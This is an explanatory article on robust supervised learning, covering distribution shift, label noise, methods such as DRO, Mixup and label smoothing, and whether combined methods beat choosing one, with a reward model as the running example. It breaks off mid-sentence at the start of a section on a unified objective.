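# Can combined robustness methods replace choosing one when the dominant shift is unknown?

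## What are the ways a model can fail, and which methods address each?

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict labels from labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of the animal or patient records with the diagnosis. A model that does well on such examples can still do badly in use. Robust supervised learning studies why this happens and how to change the training so that it happens less. Most of its methods target a single cause of failure, so choosing a method means guessing which failure will matter. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying several methods in one training run and using an automatic search to set the mix. The paper has a first and a revised version, with different experiments.

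### Ordinary training and where it falls short

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, $h$ for a model and $\ell(h(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ideally one would minimise the average loss over $P^\star$, the distribution that generates the data. Nobody has $P^\star$, only $n$ examples drawn from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is simply ordinary training, picks the model with the lowest average loss on those examples:

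$$\hat h_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons this substitution can go wrong. First, the sample may be too small, so that the model fits chance patterns in it and inputs missing from the sample get zero weight. Second, the data may be contaminated by measurement errors or wrong labels, so that the examples come from a distorted version of $P^\star$. Third, the model may be deployed in an environment whose distribution differs from $P^\star$.

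Blanchet and colleagues distinguish contamination from a change in the environment partly by timing. Contamination happens before training, so a statistician who knows about it can try to undo it by looking for the most favourable clean distribution that could have produced the dirty data. A change in the environment comes after training, when it is too late to correct anything, so the natural response is to prepare for the worst case. The two problems therefore call for opposite attitudes towards the same kind of uncertainty, optimism for contamination and pessimism for a change in the environment.

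A fourth failure is input perturbation, where small random or malicious changes are made to individual inputs that should not change the right answer. It formally belongs with changes in the environment, but it makes sense to treat it separately because it has its own methods.

### The running example: a reward model

Developers of language models collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which response is better. They then train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. In the usual formulation, which Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, also adopt, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

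$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of 2 points thus means a probability of about 0.88. Training minimises the average of $-\log P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)$ over the annotated pairs, which is ERM with this loss.

Hanselle and colleagues open with this example because it has all of these problems at once. Their data come from HH-RLHF, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its base part holds 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. A conversation typically supplies about four comparisons, so the helpfulness data cover only about 11,000 conversations, a small number compared with everything people might ask an assistant. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about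 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues had when they chose whom to keep working with.

The labels are also unreliable. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a similar procedure, annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

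At deployment, a reward model can also face what Le and colleagues call a "preference-domain shift", in which prompts, response styles and annotation rules all differ from those of its training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even if users stay the same, reinforcement learning can lead the language model to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

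### Is a disputed label a wrong label?

The term "label noise" suggests that a true label exists and that somebody recorded it badly. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) formalises it this way, with a corrupting function that turns the true label into the observed one. This description is right for a mislabelled animal but at best partly right for human preferences.

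*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In samples the researchers checked by hand, most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts. For example, one person wants a long answer about necklaces and another wants a short one, and a prompt that asks the model to "pretend" to be a database server has two sensible readings. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

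*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that judgments in data with repeated ratings often fall into clusters or opposite camps rather than scattering around a shared opinion. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the same annotator may judge differently on different days, and argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve this. Below, "label noise" therefore refers broadly to unreliable labels, but methods that assume each label has one correct answer are less justified for preferences than for photographs.

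### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training data and the deployment data. There are many kinds of shift, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Wiles and colleagues use a toy world of coloured shapes, in which the task is to name the shape and the colour is a nuisance.

A model can fail on *new domains*, where the nuisance attribute takes a value that never occurred in training, such as red shapes for a model that has seen only blue and green ones. In symbols, $p_{\mathrm{train}}(a)=0$ but $p_{\mathrm{test}}(a)>0$ for some value $a$. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives a medical example, the Camelyon17 benchmark, in which the training images of tissue come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides can mislead the model.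 For a reward model, a new domain might be a language that no annotator worked in.

*Changed subgroup proportions.* All groups occur in training, but in the wrong amounts. If $p_g$ is the distribution within group $g$, then *Mind the GAP* (2024) writes the test distribution as

$$p_{\mathrm{test}}=\sum_g \beta_g\,p_g$$

with weights $\beta_g$ that nobody knows at training time. Programming questions might make up a fiftieth of the annotated prompts and half of the real ones.

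A model can fail by relying on a *spurious correlation*, in which a nuisance attribute is correlated with the label in training but not later. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses the familiar example of cows, mostly photographed on grass, and camels, mostly photographed on sand. A model can score well by using the ground to classify the animal, but then it can fail on a photo of a cow on a beach. In preference data, length could be such an attribute, since longer answers tend to look more helpful.

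A model can fail because the right answer changes for the same inputs, which the literature calls concept shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the label stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which the same patient features lead to a different outcome. Bai and colleagues found an extreme case in preference judgments. A model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance (about 50%) on harmlessness, and the reverse also held. To score that low, a model has to prefer the wrong response systematically, presumably because a willing answer to a dangerous request looks helpful.

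These kinds are less distinct than the list suggests. *Mind the GAP* defines a group by label and nuisance attribute together, so "cow on sand" is its own group. Under this definition, a spurious correlation is a case of wrong group proportions. *Change is Hard* (2023) also counts attributes wholly absent from training as subpopulation shift. Real shifts also mix these kinds. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* notes that when the inputs and their relation to the label change together, a strategy built for only one of those changes cannot handle both. The preference benchmark of Hanselle and colleagues has this kind of mixed shift, because they train on helpfulness comparisons and test on harmlessness comparisons, which differ in both the prompts and the criterion.

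### Methods for scarce data

Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM) fills the gaps between training examples by replacing each one with a small cloud of copies. It minimises the average loss over all the clouds:

$$\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\sim \nu_i}\big[\ell(h(\tilde x),\tilde y)\big]$$

Here the cloud $\nu_i$ is a distribution centred on example $i$. In the common version, each pass through the data adds fresh Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to the input and leaves the label unchanged. Hanselle and colleagues use a fixed language model to turn each conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers before training. Noise can be added to these numbers, whereas adding it to a sentence makes no obvious sense.

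Mixup creates new examples by blending two old ones:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,\qquad \lambda\sim\mathrm{Beta}(a,a)$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, Mixup gives an image that is 70% cow and 30% camel the label "0.7 cow, 0.3 camel". A small $a$ keeps most blends close to one of the originals, while $a=1$ makes all proportions equally likely. Training on these blends encourages predictions that change evenly between examples. Whether blending is meaningful for preferences is debatable. The first version of the paper omits Mixup from the reward-model experiment on the grounds that a blend of two preference labels is ill-defined, but the revised version includes it.

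### Methods for doubtful labels

Label smoothing trains the model on slightly less certain labels. With $K$ classes and a strength $\alpha$, the target for the annotated class drops from 1 to $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$, and every other class receives $\alpha/K$. For a pair of responses and $\alpha=0.2$, the target probability for the chosen response is 0.9, and the loss increases if the model's probability moves above or below that.

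Label relaxation drops the second penalty. It replaces the label with a whole set of acceptable ones,

$$Q_i^\alpha=\Big\{p:\ \sum_{y\neq y_i}p(y)\le\alpha\Big\}$$

and charges nothing for a prediction inside the set. A prediction outside pays according to its distance from the nearest member, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two probability distributions are. With $\alpha=0.2$, any probability from 0.8 to 1 for the chosen response is free.

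Both methods apply the same $\alpha$ to every example, whether the annotators split evenly on a pair or all agreed. This seems a real limitation given what Zhang and colleagues found.

### Methods for perturbed inputs

Adversarial training looks for the most damaging small change to each input and trains on the altered version:

$$\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(h(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$$

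The inner search is usually approximate. The program computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a few steps that way, and pulls the input back whenever it moves more than $\varepsilon$ from its starting point.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same thought to distributions. It fixes an ambiguity set, that is, a set of distributions close to the training data that the method treats as possible, and minimises the loss under the worst of them. The Wasserstein version measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance $W_p$, roughly the effort of carrying probability from one place to another:

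$$\min_h \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_n)\le\varrho}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

Here $P_n$ stands for the training sample and $\varrho$ for the size of the set. Adversarial training is the special case in which each example has its own fixed limit on how far it can move. In the general version, all examples share one limit, so the adversary can concentrate the movement on a few vulnerable examples. The distinction matters less in practice than in theory. The method Hanselle and colleagues call W-DRO searches example by example, as adversarial training does. In their reward model, it changes the 1,024 numbers rather than the words, and it is an open question whether a small change to those numbers matches any rewording that a user would write.

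### Methods for shifted proportions

If the deployment data may contain the same kinds of example in other amounts, the obvious precaution is to give more weight to the examples that currently go badly. KL-based reweighting (KL-DRO) does this through an ambiguity set that holds only reweighted versions of the training sample, within a limit on the KL divergence. Blanchet and colleagues picture an adversary who redistributes importance among the examples on a fixed budget. The search for the worst case has a closed form, and training then minimises

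$$\mathcal{L}=\tau\log\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\exp(\ell_i/\tau)\Big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Each example counts in proportion to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$. Take two examples with losses of 0.2 and 1.2: at $\tau=1$ the harder one counts about 2.7 times as much, and at $\tau=0.5$ about 7.4 times. A very large $\tau$ gives back the plain average of ERM.

An example may have a high loss because it belongs to a rare group, in which case it should get extra weight, or because its label is wrong, in which case extra weight makes the model learn the mistake. Reversing the sign of the losses and of the whole expression gives the method's optimistic counterpart, which puts less weight on high-loss examples. This is a form of distributionally favourable optimisation (DFO), which minimises the loss under the best distribution in the ambiguity set. The losses alone are not enough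 to determine which of the two methods is appropriate.

Group DRO needs more information, namely which group each training example belongs to, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_h\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_g}[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

Reweighting whole groups by their average losses, with the reweighting strength at its limit, leads to the same objective. Because the weights apply to groups, a single mislabelled example has less influence. Both methods can only redistribute weight among training examples. They offer some protection against changed proportions, and against spurious correlations when a few counterexamples exist, but they cannot upweight a hospital or language that has no training examples.

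All of these methods, from VRM to Group DRO, fit one general formula, which makes a combined training procedure conceivable.

### How to measure success

Accuracy is the share of examples the model gets right. For a reward model, this means the share of pairs in which the response people chose gets the higher score. Some experiments instead report the error, which is the share the model gets wrong.

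The Brier score also looks at the probabilities. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K (p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. With two classes, a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.02 if it comes true and 1.62 if it does not, and a forecast of 0.5 costs 0.5 either way. (Anyone who counts only one of the two classes gets half these figures, so comparisons across papers need care.)

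Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the question of whether stated confidence can be believed. The usual procedure sorts predictions into bins by confidence, 15 bins of equal width in the revised version of Hanselle and colleagues, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_b$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

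A reward model that is 90% sure about each of a hundred pairs and right about 70 of them has an ECE of 0.2.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which the first version reports, is the average loss on the worst 10% of examples. It picks up rare but severe failures, but a low CVaR can mean either that a model does well on the hard cases or that its predictions are all close to fifty-fifty, and only the other measures can distinguish the two. Suppose a model is right on nine pairs in ten and gives the chosen response a probability of only 0.05 on the rest. Its CVaR is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. A model that answers fifty-fifty on every pair has a CVaR of only $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, because that is its loss on every pair, even though its predictions carry no information.

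Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Average accuracy can hide failure on a subgroup, as the Waterbirds benchmark shows. The benchmark contains pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and 4,555 of its 4,795 training images show the bird in its usual setting. A model that classified birds only by background would be right on those images and wrong on the other 240, giving it an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

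### Two kinds of validation data

Every method above requires choosing a strength ($\sigma$, $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ or $\varrho$, and $\tau$). The training loss is a poor guide because it is usually lowest with the method switched off. The standard practice is to try several values and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are examples held back from training. The choice of validation examples may matter as much as the choice of method.

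In-distribution validation uses held-out data that resemble the training data. For the reward model, those are further helpfulness comparisons. Everyone has such data, but they don't reflect the coming shift. Shifted validation uses data from a changed environment, and the revised version of the paper separates two forms of it. The first uses data from the same shift that the model will face. For the reward model, Hanselle and colleagues choose settings on one half of the harmlessness comparisons and report results on the other half. They treat this as an oracle, a reference for comparison that real users will seldom have because it requires examples from the future. The second form uses data from a different shift. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 19 types of artificial corruption, they sort the types into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, choose settings on three of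 these groups and test on the fourth. The preference data don't allow this test because they contain only one shifted environment.

A benchmark's labels do not always show which kind applies. The official validation split of Waterbirds comes from the test distribution, so anyone who tunes on it is using data from the shifted distribution, even if they don't intend to.

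## Can the dominant failure be identified before deployment?

The argument for combining methods starts from ignorance. In the first version of their paper, Hanselle and colleagues write that practitioners rarely know beforehand which source of uncertainty dominates their task. Selecting one method then commits them to one failure, "regardless of which failure modes actually arise in the data". Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

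1. Several failures can occur together in one application.
2. Nobody can tell from the training data which of them will do the most damage in use.
3. A specialised method helps mainly against its own failure.
4. So choosing a single specialised method is a bet on one failure.

Even if all of this is right, choosing one method may still be a better bet than combining several. That depends on how much a developer can find out about the dominant failure before deployment, which is the subject of premise 2. Premises 1 and 3 are easier to check.

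### Overlapping failures and narrow methods

Failures can occur together, as with the reward model, whose developers face scarce data, unreliable labels and changed prompts all at once. For distribution shift, there are some measurements of whether one failure usually dominates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on census and traffic data from one place or year, tested them on another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and label.

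Models that predict the severity of road accidents lost 21.6 percentage points when moved from California to Oregon, and 60% of the loss came from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. For models that predict who has public health insurance, the changed relation accounted for 62% of the loss between Nebraska and Louisiana. But a model of taxi journeys lost 16.1 points between New York and Bogotá, all of it from the changed relation, while an insurance model moved from 2010 to 2017 data got worse mostly because the inputs changed. Mixed causes are therefore common, but so are cases where one cause explains nearly all of the loss. In those cases, anyone who knew the cause would naturally choose a specialised method.

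The claim that specialised methods are narrow also holds up fairly well. Liu and colleagues found that methods ranked differently from one shift to another. A method can even fail under shifts close to the one it was designed for. Group DRO guards against changes in the proportions of groups, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that the method remains vulnerable when the examples within a group change. This often happens in minority groups, where the training sample is small.

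Some methods overlap, though. Hanselle and colleagues show that for linear models with squared loss, VRM and W-DRO both amount to penalties on large weights, although researchers developed VRM for scarce data and W-DRO for shifted or perturbed inputs. Picking the wrong one of these two may therefore do less harm than their different purposes suggest.

### What the training data cannot show

Let $P$ be the distribution that produced the training data and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. Suppose that either of two deployment distributions, $Q_1$ or $Q_2$, could follow the same training sample. Every quantity a developer can compute from that sample, such as an average, a loss or a validation score, is the same in both cases, so the developer cannot determine from the training data alone which one will occur. Doing so requires an outside assumption or observation that connects $P$ to $Q$.

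Sometimes data from the deployment environment isn't available in advance. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* lists several such cases. A company that learns a treatment policy from a past experiment cannot observe the environment where the policy will later operate. A model that classifies the sentiment of social media posts will have to classify posts that nobody has written yet, on topics that may not exist yet. For hospital readmissions, the data exist, but privacy rules and separate data systems keep many institutions from using them to build a local model.

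A developer who tests only on data resembling the training set can miss a serious failure under shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies provenance shift, in which data come from several sources and the association between source and label changes. Ordinary training soon reached high worst-group accuracy on held-out data that resembled the training set. On shifted data, worst-group accuracy rose slowly or fell as training went on, although the overall shares of labels and of sources had not changed. It never came close to the accuracy on the held-out data, so stopping training at a different point would not have closed the gap.

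Failures already present in the data can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose that among 1,000 photographs labelled "cow", 20 show a cow on a beach and another 20 show a mislabelled camel. A model that relies on the ground beneath the animal might give "cow" a probability of 0.05 on all forty, so each has a loss of about 3.0. Training should give the cows more weight and the camels less, but a method that uses only losses has to treat them alike. A person could sort the photographs in a few minutes, but may not be able to tell whether a disputed preference between two chatbot responses is a labelling error.

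Training data can still reveal some failures before deployment. Developers can estimate how unreliable their labels are by having a second person label a sample, as Anthropic's researchers in effect did when they compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers'. They can check whether data are scarce by training on half the sample and measuring how much adding the other half improves the result. If someone recorded which group each example belongs to, counting the examples in each group exposes an imbalance. But nobody can use this information to rank the known problems against an unknown shift. An agreement rate of 63% looks alarming, but the change in prompts could do more harm or less.

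### What can be learned from elsewhere

Developers have more information than the training set alone, which is the obvious reply to the argument from ignorance. A hospital usually knows something about the patients it is about to serve, and a company knows whether it is about to launch in a new country. Developers can also use metadata such as dates and hospital names to simulate a shift, by holding out the latest year or one whole hospital. Earlier deployments help too if the next one resembles them, but that resemblance can't be assumed. Even with the same task and the same training state, Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms varied a lot between target states.

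Unlabelled data from the new environment are often easy to collect, and they can show whether the inputs have changed, but not whether the right answers for those inputs have changed. For example, if employers in a new state hire differently, its residents' census records may look like the ones the model was trained on while its predictions go wrong. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems showing that it is impossible in general to predict a model's degradation. In practice, methods that estimate accuracy without labels have had partial success. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared 10 of them on 29 shifted test datasets with 1,444 trained models, and found that they worked for some kinds of shift, such as artificial image corruptions, but could not handle the full variety of real ones.

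A small labelled sample from the target changes the situation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a method called DISDE for the common case where a developer has enough labelled target data to test a model but too little to train a new one. It divides the rise in loss into three terms. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ when labels follow the training relation, and $R_Q(x)$ the same when they follow the target relation. Let $S$ be a distribution over inputs that are reasonably common in both places. Then

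$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

$S$ is necessary because one can compare the two relations only on inputs that occur in both distributions. If the training data include nobody over 25, they contain no information about how being 60 used to relate to employment.

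DISDE can't sample from $S$ directly, so it reweights the training and target data. It trains a second classifier to estimate the probability that an input came from the target rather than the training data. With equally large samples, a training example with an estimated probability of 0.3 gets a weight proportional to 0.3, and a target example with the same probability gets a weight proportional to 0.7. Inputs that clearly belong to one side therefore get little weight.

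Each term suggests a different remedy. If familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, reweighting the training data may be enough. A changed relation calls for new labels or for an input that was missing, and new inputs call for more examples of that kind. Cai and colleagues tried this on models that predict employment from census records, in situations where they had arranged the shift themselves and so knew the right answer:

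| Training data | Target | Diagnosis | Remedy | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out | Maryland | Changed relation | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25 | General population | New inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | General population | More of the harder familiar inputs | Reweight | 69% → 80% |

The two age problems would be hard to distinguish by accuracy alone (66% and 69%), but one required new data and the other only new weights. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary and recommend treating them as broadly similar.

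DISDE also helped explain why a specialised method had failed to improve land-use classification in satellite images. The training images were from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 onwards. The method, DANN, uses unlabelled target images to learn features whose distribution looks the same in both periods. It reduced the loss from changed features, but the relation between those features and the labels became much less stable, and DANN did no better than ERM. A method can therefore reduce the kind of loss it was built to address while another kind increases.

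A real drop in performance can have more than two causes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop among its causes with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could occur. Suppose a change in patients alone would lower accuracy by 2 points, a change in treatment alone by 4, and both together by 10. The change in patients accounts for 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4, and the change in treatment gets the other 6. Of the 10 points, 4 arise only because the two changes coincide, and the rule splits those 4 evenly. When causes of failure interact this strongly, the question of which one dominates may not have a very meaningful answer.

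### Modelling the shift before choosing a method

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE more widely. Among 169 pairs of training and target environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, they attribute the fall mainly to a changed relation between inputs and labels in 80% of cases by one count in the paper and 87.2% by another. They suspect that missing columns are the reason. A census table omits much of what determines a person's income, and the omitted factors differ between places. Images and texts usually contain most of the information needed to label them, so Liu and colleagues expect the problem to be rarer there unless the labels are very noisy. Preference data may be an exception, because the criterion for a good answer can change while the text stays the same.

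In a case study, Liu and colleagues used a diagnosis to improve a model. The model, built to predict whether Californians earn more than \$50,000, was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% in Puerto Rico, mostly because the relation between the inputs and income differed. Using a small decision tree, they traced the problem to college-educated people in occupations such as management, business and education. They guessed that language was involved, since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency from the census database, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California.

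Adding this column improved all 22 algorithms tested in Puerto Rico but made no significant difference in South Dakota. Drawing 250 labelled examples from the troubled group in Puerto Rico also helped more than drawing the same number at random from Puerto Rico. The paper presents the study as an illustration rather than rigorous evidence, which seems right because the guess about language came from people who knew something about Puerto Rico.

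In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong, one of the co-authors, uses these findings to criticize DRO. He says researchers choose ambiguity sets largely for mathematical convenience and leave the details to whoever applies the method. His group found that the worst-case distribution a DRO model had optimized for did not match the real target states. Training tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from KL-DRO improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly lowered overall accuracy. Namkoong proposes building the ambiguity set from observed differences between environments, for example by allowing shifts only in variables that have shifted before.

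This challenges combined methods as well as single ones. Tuning can change the size of a generic perturbation, but it can't turn Gaussian noise into a missing language variable. Modelling the shift, however, is risky when there is little evidence about it. In Namkoong's own experiments, performance varied a lot with the choice of variables. The best evidence for that choice comes from labelled target data, which a developer typically gets from a pilot or after the model is in use. Premise 2 is therefore much weaker for a developer who can run a pilot, such as a hospital group that opens one site at a time, than for one making a first release to an unfamiliar public.

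### Learning to choose: OOD-Chameleon

Experience with other datasets offers a way to choose without target data. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, trained a model to look at a description of a dataset and predict which training algorithm will suit it, before anyone trains on that dataset. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.)

The five candidates are ERM, Group DRO, oversampling, undersampling, and logit adjustment. Oversampling repeats examples from small groups, undersampling discards examples from large ones, and logit adjustment makes the model separate small groups from the rest by a wider margin. Groups are again combinations of class and attribute.

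To learn which candidate suits which data, the selector must be trained on many datasets with different shifts. Jiang and Teney create these by resampling a few large datasets. They set the size of each training set and the amount of three distortions, measured by the share of examples in which class and attribute agree, the share in one class, and the share with one attribute value. A share of 0.5 means no distortion. For example, a training set with 45 cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 5 camels on grass and 45 camels on sand has an agreement share of 0.9, while the other two shares are 0.5. The test set always has the same number of examples from each group.

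The researchers then run all five algorithms on every training set and record the worst-group error. An algorithm counts as suitable if its error is within 5 percentage points of the lowest. They train a small neural network to predict which algorithms are suitable from the three shares, the number of examples, and a measure of how easily a model can learn the attribute compared with the class. In the synthetic experiments, the network also receives the number of input dimensions. On a new dataset, the user runs the algorithm that the network predicts is most likely to be suitable.

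The synthetic experiments used 9,240 tasks, a fifth of them held back for testing. For images, Jiang and Teney built 720 tasks from CelebA (celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing lipstick). They trained the selector on 80% of these and tested it on the rest, then tested it without retraining on 129 tasks from MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors), 180 from Colored-MNIST (coloured digits) and 100 from OfficeHome (objects in photographs and drawings). For text, they trained it on tasks from CivilComments (recognising toxic comments) and tested it on further CivilComments tasks and 180 from MultiNLI (logical relations between sentences). Most of the models were a single trainable layer on top of a fixed pre-trained network.

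On the synthetic tasks, the selector chose a suitable algorithm 86.3% of the time. The resulting worst-group error was 19.9%, against 19.0% for a perfect choice on every task and 22.7% for the single algorithm that did best on the training tasks. The image results below use two pre-trained networks, ResNet18 and CLIP, and give the worst-group error in per cent:

| Tasks and network | Always ERM | Best fixed algorithm | OOD-Chameleon | Perfect choice per task |
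|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 57.8 | 49.8 (undersampling) | 47.7 | 44.9 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 49.1 | 41.4 (logit adjustment) | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| MetaShift, ResNet18 | 47.1 | 40.1 (undersampling) | 39.0 | 36.4 |
| MetaShift, CLIP | 35.6 | 28.0 (logit adjustment) | 27.2 | 24.5 |

OOD-Chameleon beats every fixed choice in all four rows, but always using the best fixed algorithm would give most of the improvement over ERM. The selector adds another 0.8 to 2.3 points, roughly a quarter to a half of what a perfect choice would add beyond the best fixed algorithm. The comparison slightly disadvantages the selector, because the best fixed algorithm is identified with hindsight and differs between the two networks. The selector's advantage was larger on text. With the language model BERT on CivilComments, its error was 55.8%, compared with 62.7% for the algorithm that had done best on the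 training tasks.

The group sizes in OfficeHome come from the original collection, not from a researcher's settings. With ResNet18, the selector's error was 17.9%, against 18.2% for the algorithm that had done best on the training tasks and 14.8% for a perfect choice. With CLIP, the three figures were 13.5%, 14.4% and 11.4%. The selector's advantage over that algorithm therefore holds on more natural data, but it is very small with ResNet18.

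Jiang and Teney also tried averaging the predictions of several methods. This takes several times as much computation for each new dataset, and it did worse than the selector. The result is a reason to doubt that more methods are always better, although averaging separately trained models differs from applying several techniques in one training run.

When the researchers replaced the neural network with a simple decision tree, whose rules are readable, performance barely dropped. For severe shifts, the tree selects undersampling if there is enough data to discard some, and logit adjustment if there is little. Group DRO also does well with ample data and fairly large shifts. For mild shifts, ERM or oversampling works best.

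Training data carry no information about the future, but OOD-Chameleon can do without target data because it fixes its goal in advance as low error on the worst group. It then only has to measure how unbalanced the training groups are, which it can do by counting. Somebody still has to say which attribute defines the groups. Jiang and Teney tested a substitute for this knowledge by clustering the images and treating the clusters as attributes. The share of suitable choices fell from 75.0% to 73.2% on CelebA with ResNet18 and from 78.5% to 72.0% with CLIP. On MetaShift it rose with ResNet18 and fell with CLIP. These results are encouraging, but clustering works only if the most visible clusters correspond to the attribute that will matter, which is not guaranteed.

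The tasks in OOD-Chameleon all concern the proportions of groups, mostly with two classes and two attribute values. They don't include wrong labels, perturbed inputs or wholly new domains, and Jiang and Teney name real-world benchmarks as a next step. They state that the selector has no guarantee outside the range of shifts it trained on. They also held each algorithm's settings fixed, reasoning that a developer cannot rely on having shifted validation data. OOD-Chameleon therefore shows that a selector can learn to choose among methods for one family of failures, but not whether one could learn to choose between, say, label smoothing and adversarial training.

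### Three degrees of ignorance

Whether the argument from ignorance succeeds depends on how much the developer knows, and "the dominant failure is unknown" can describe rather different situations.

*The failure is known.* A developer who has surveyed young people and will serve the general population knows that the sample is unrepresentative and can reweight the data or collect more. Since the dominant shift is known, a combined method would need another justification, such as catching a secondary problem.

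*The failure is one of a known list.* The developer expects changed proportions or bad labels, for example, but cannot tell which will matter more. The argument for combining methods is strongest here, though it still depends on the odds. Suppose, hypothetically, that preparing for the wrong failure lowers accuracy by 10 points, and that a combined method falls 2 points short of the right specialised method in either case. If the developer gives the more likely failure a probability $p$, preparing only for that failure has an expected regret of $10(1-p)$ points, so the combined method is better whenever $p$ is below 0.8. A pilot that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 is therefore useful even though it leaves some uncertainty, because it changes the decision. A selector such as OOD-Chameleon is another option if it has been trained on the listed failures.

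*The failure is not on the list.* The usual robustness methods don't include "language", and no mixture of noise, softened labels and new weights would have supplied the California model's missing column. A combined method might still help if one of its techniques happens to discourage the model from relying on whatever later changes. But its coverage is limited to the techniques it includes, and the search that sets their strengths can respond only to failures that appear in the validation data. At this level, monitoring the model in use and collecting labels from its new environment will probably help more than a wider choice of training methods.

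## How does a combined method cover several failures in one training run?

To prepare for several possible failures in a single run, a developer has to fit the corresponding methods into one training procedure. Label smoothing edits the targets, Wasserstein DRO runs a search inside every training step, and Mixup creates new examples, but Hanselle and colleagues write all of them as versions of one objective. That objective can't be solved exactly in general, so they replace it with a four-stage procedure that an ordinary training program can run.

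### One objective with three choices

The general objective is

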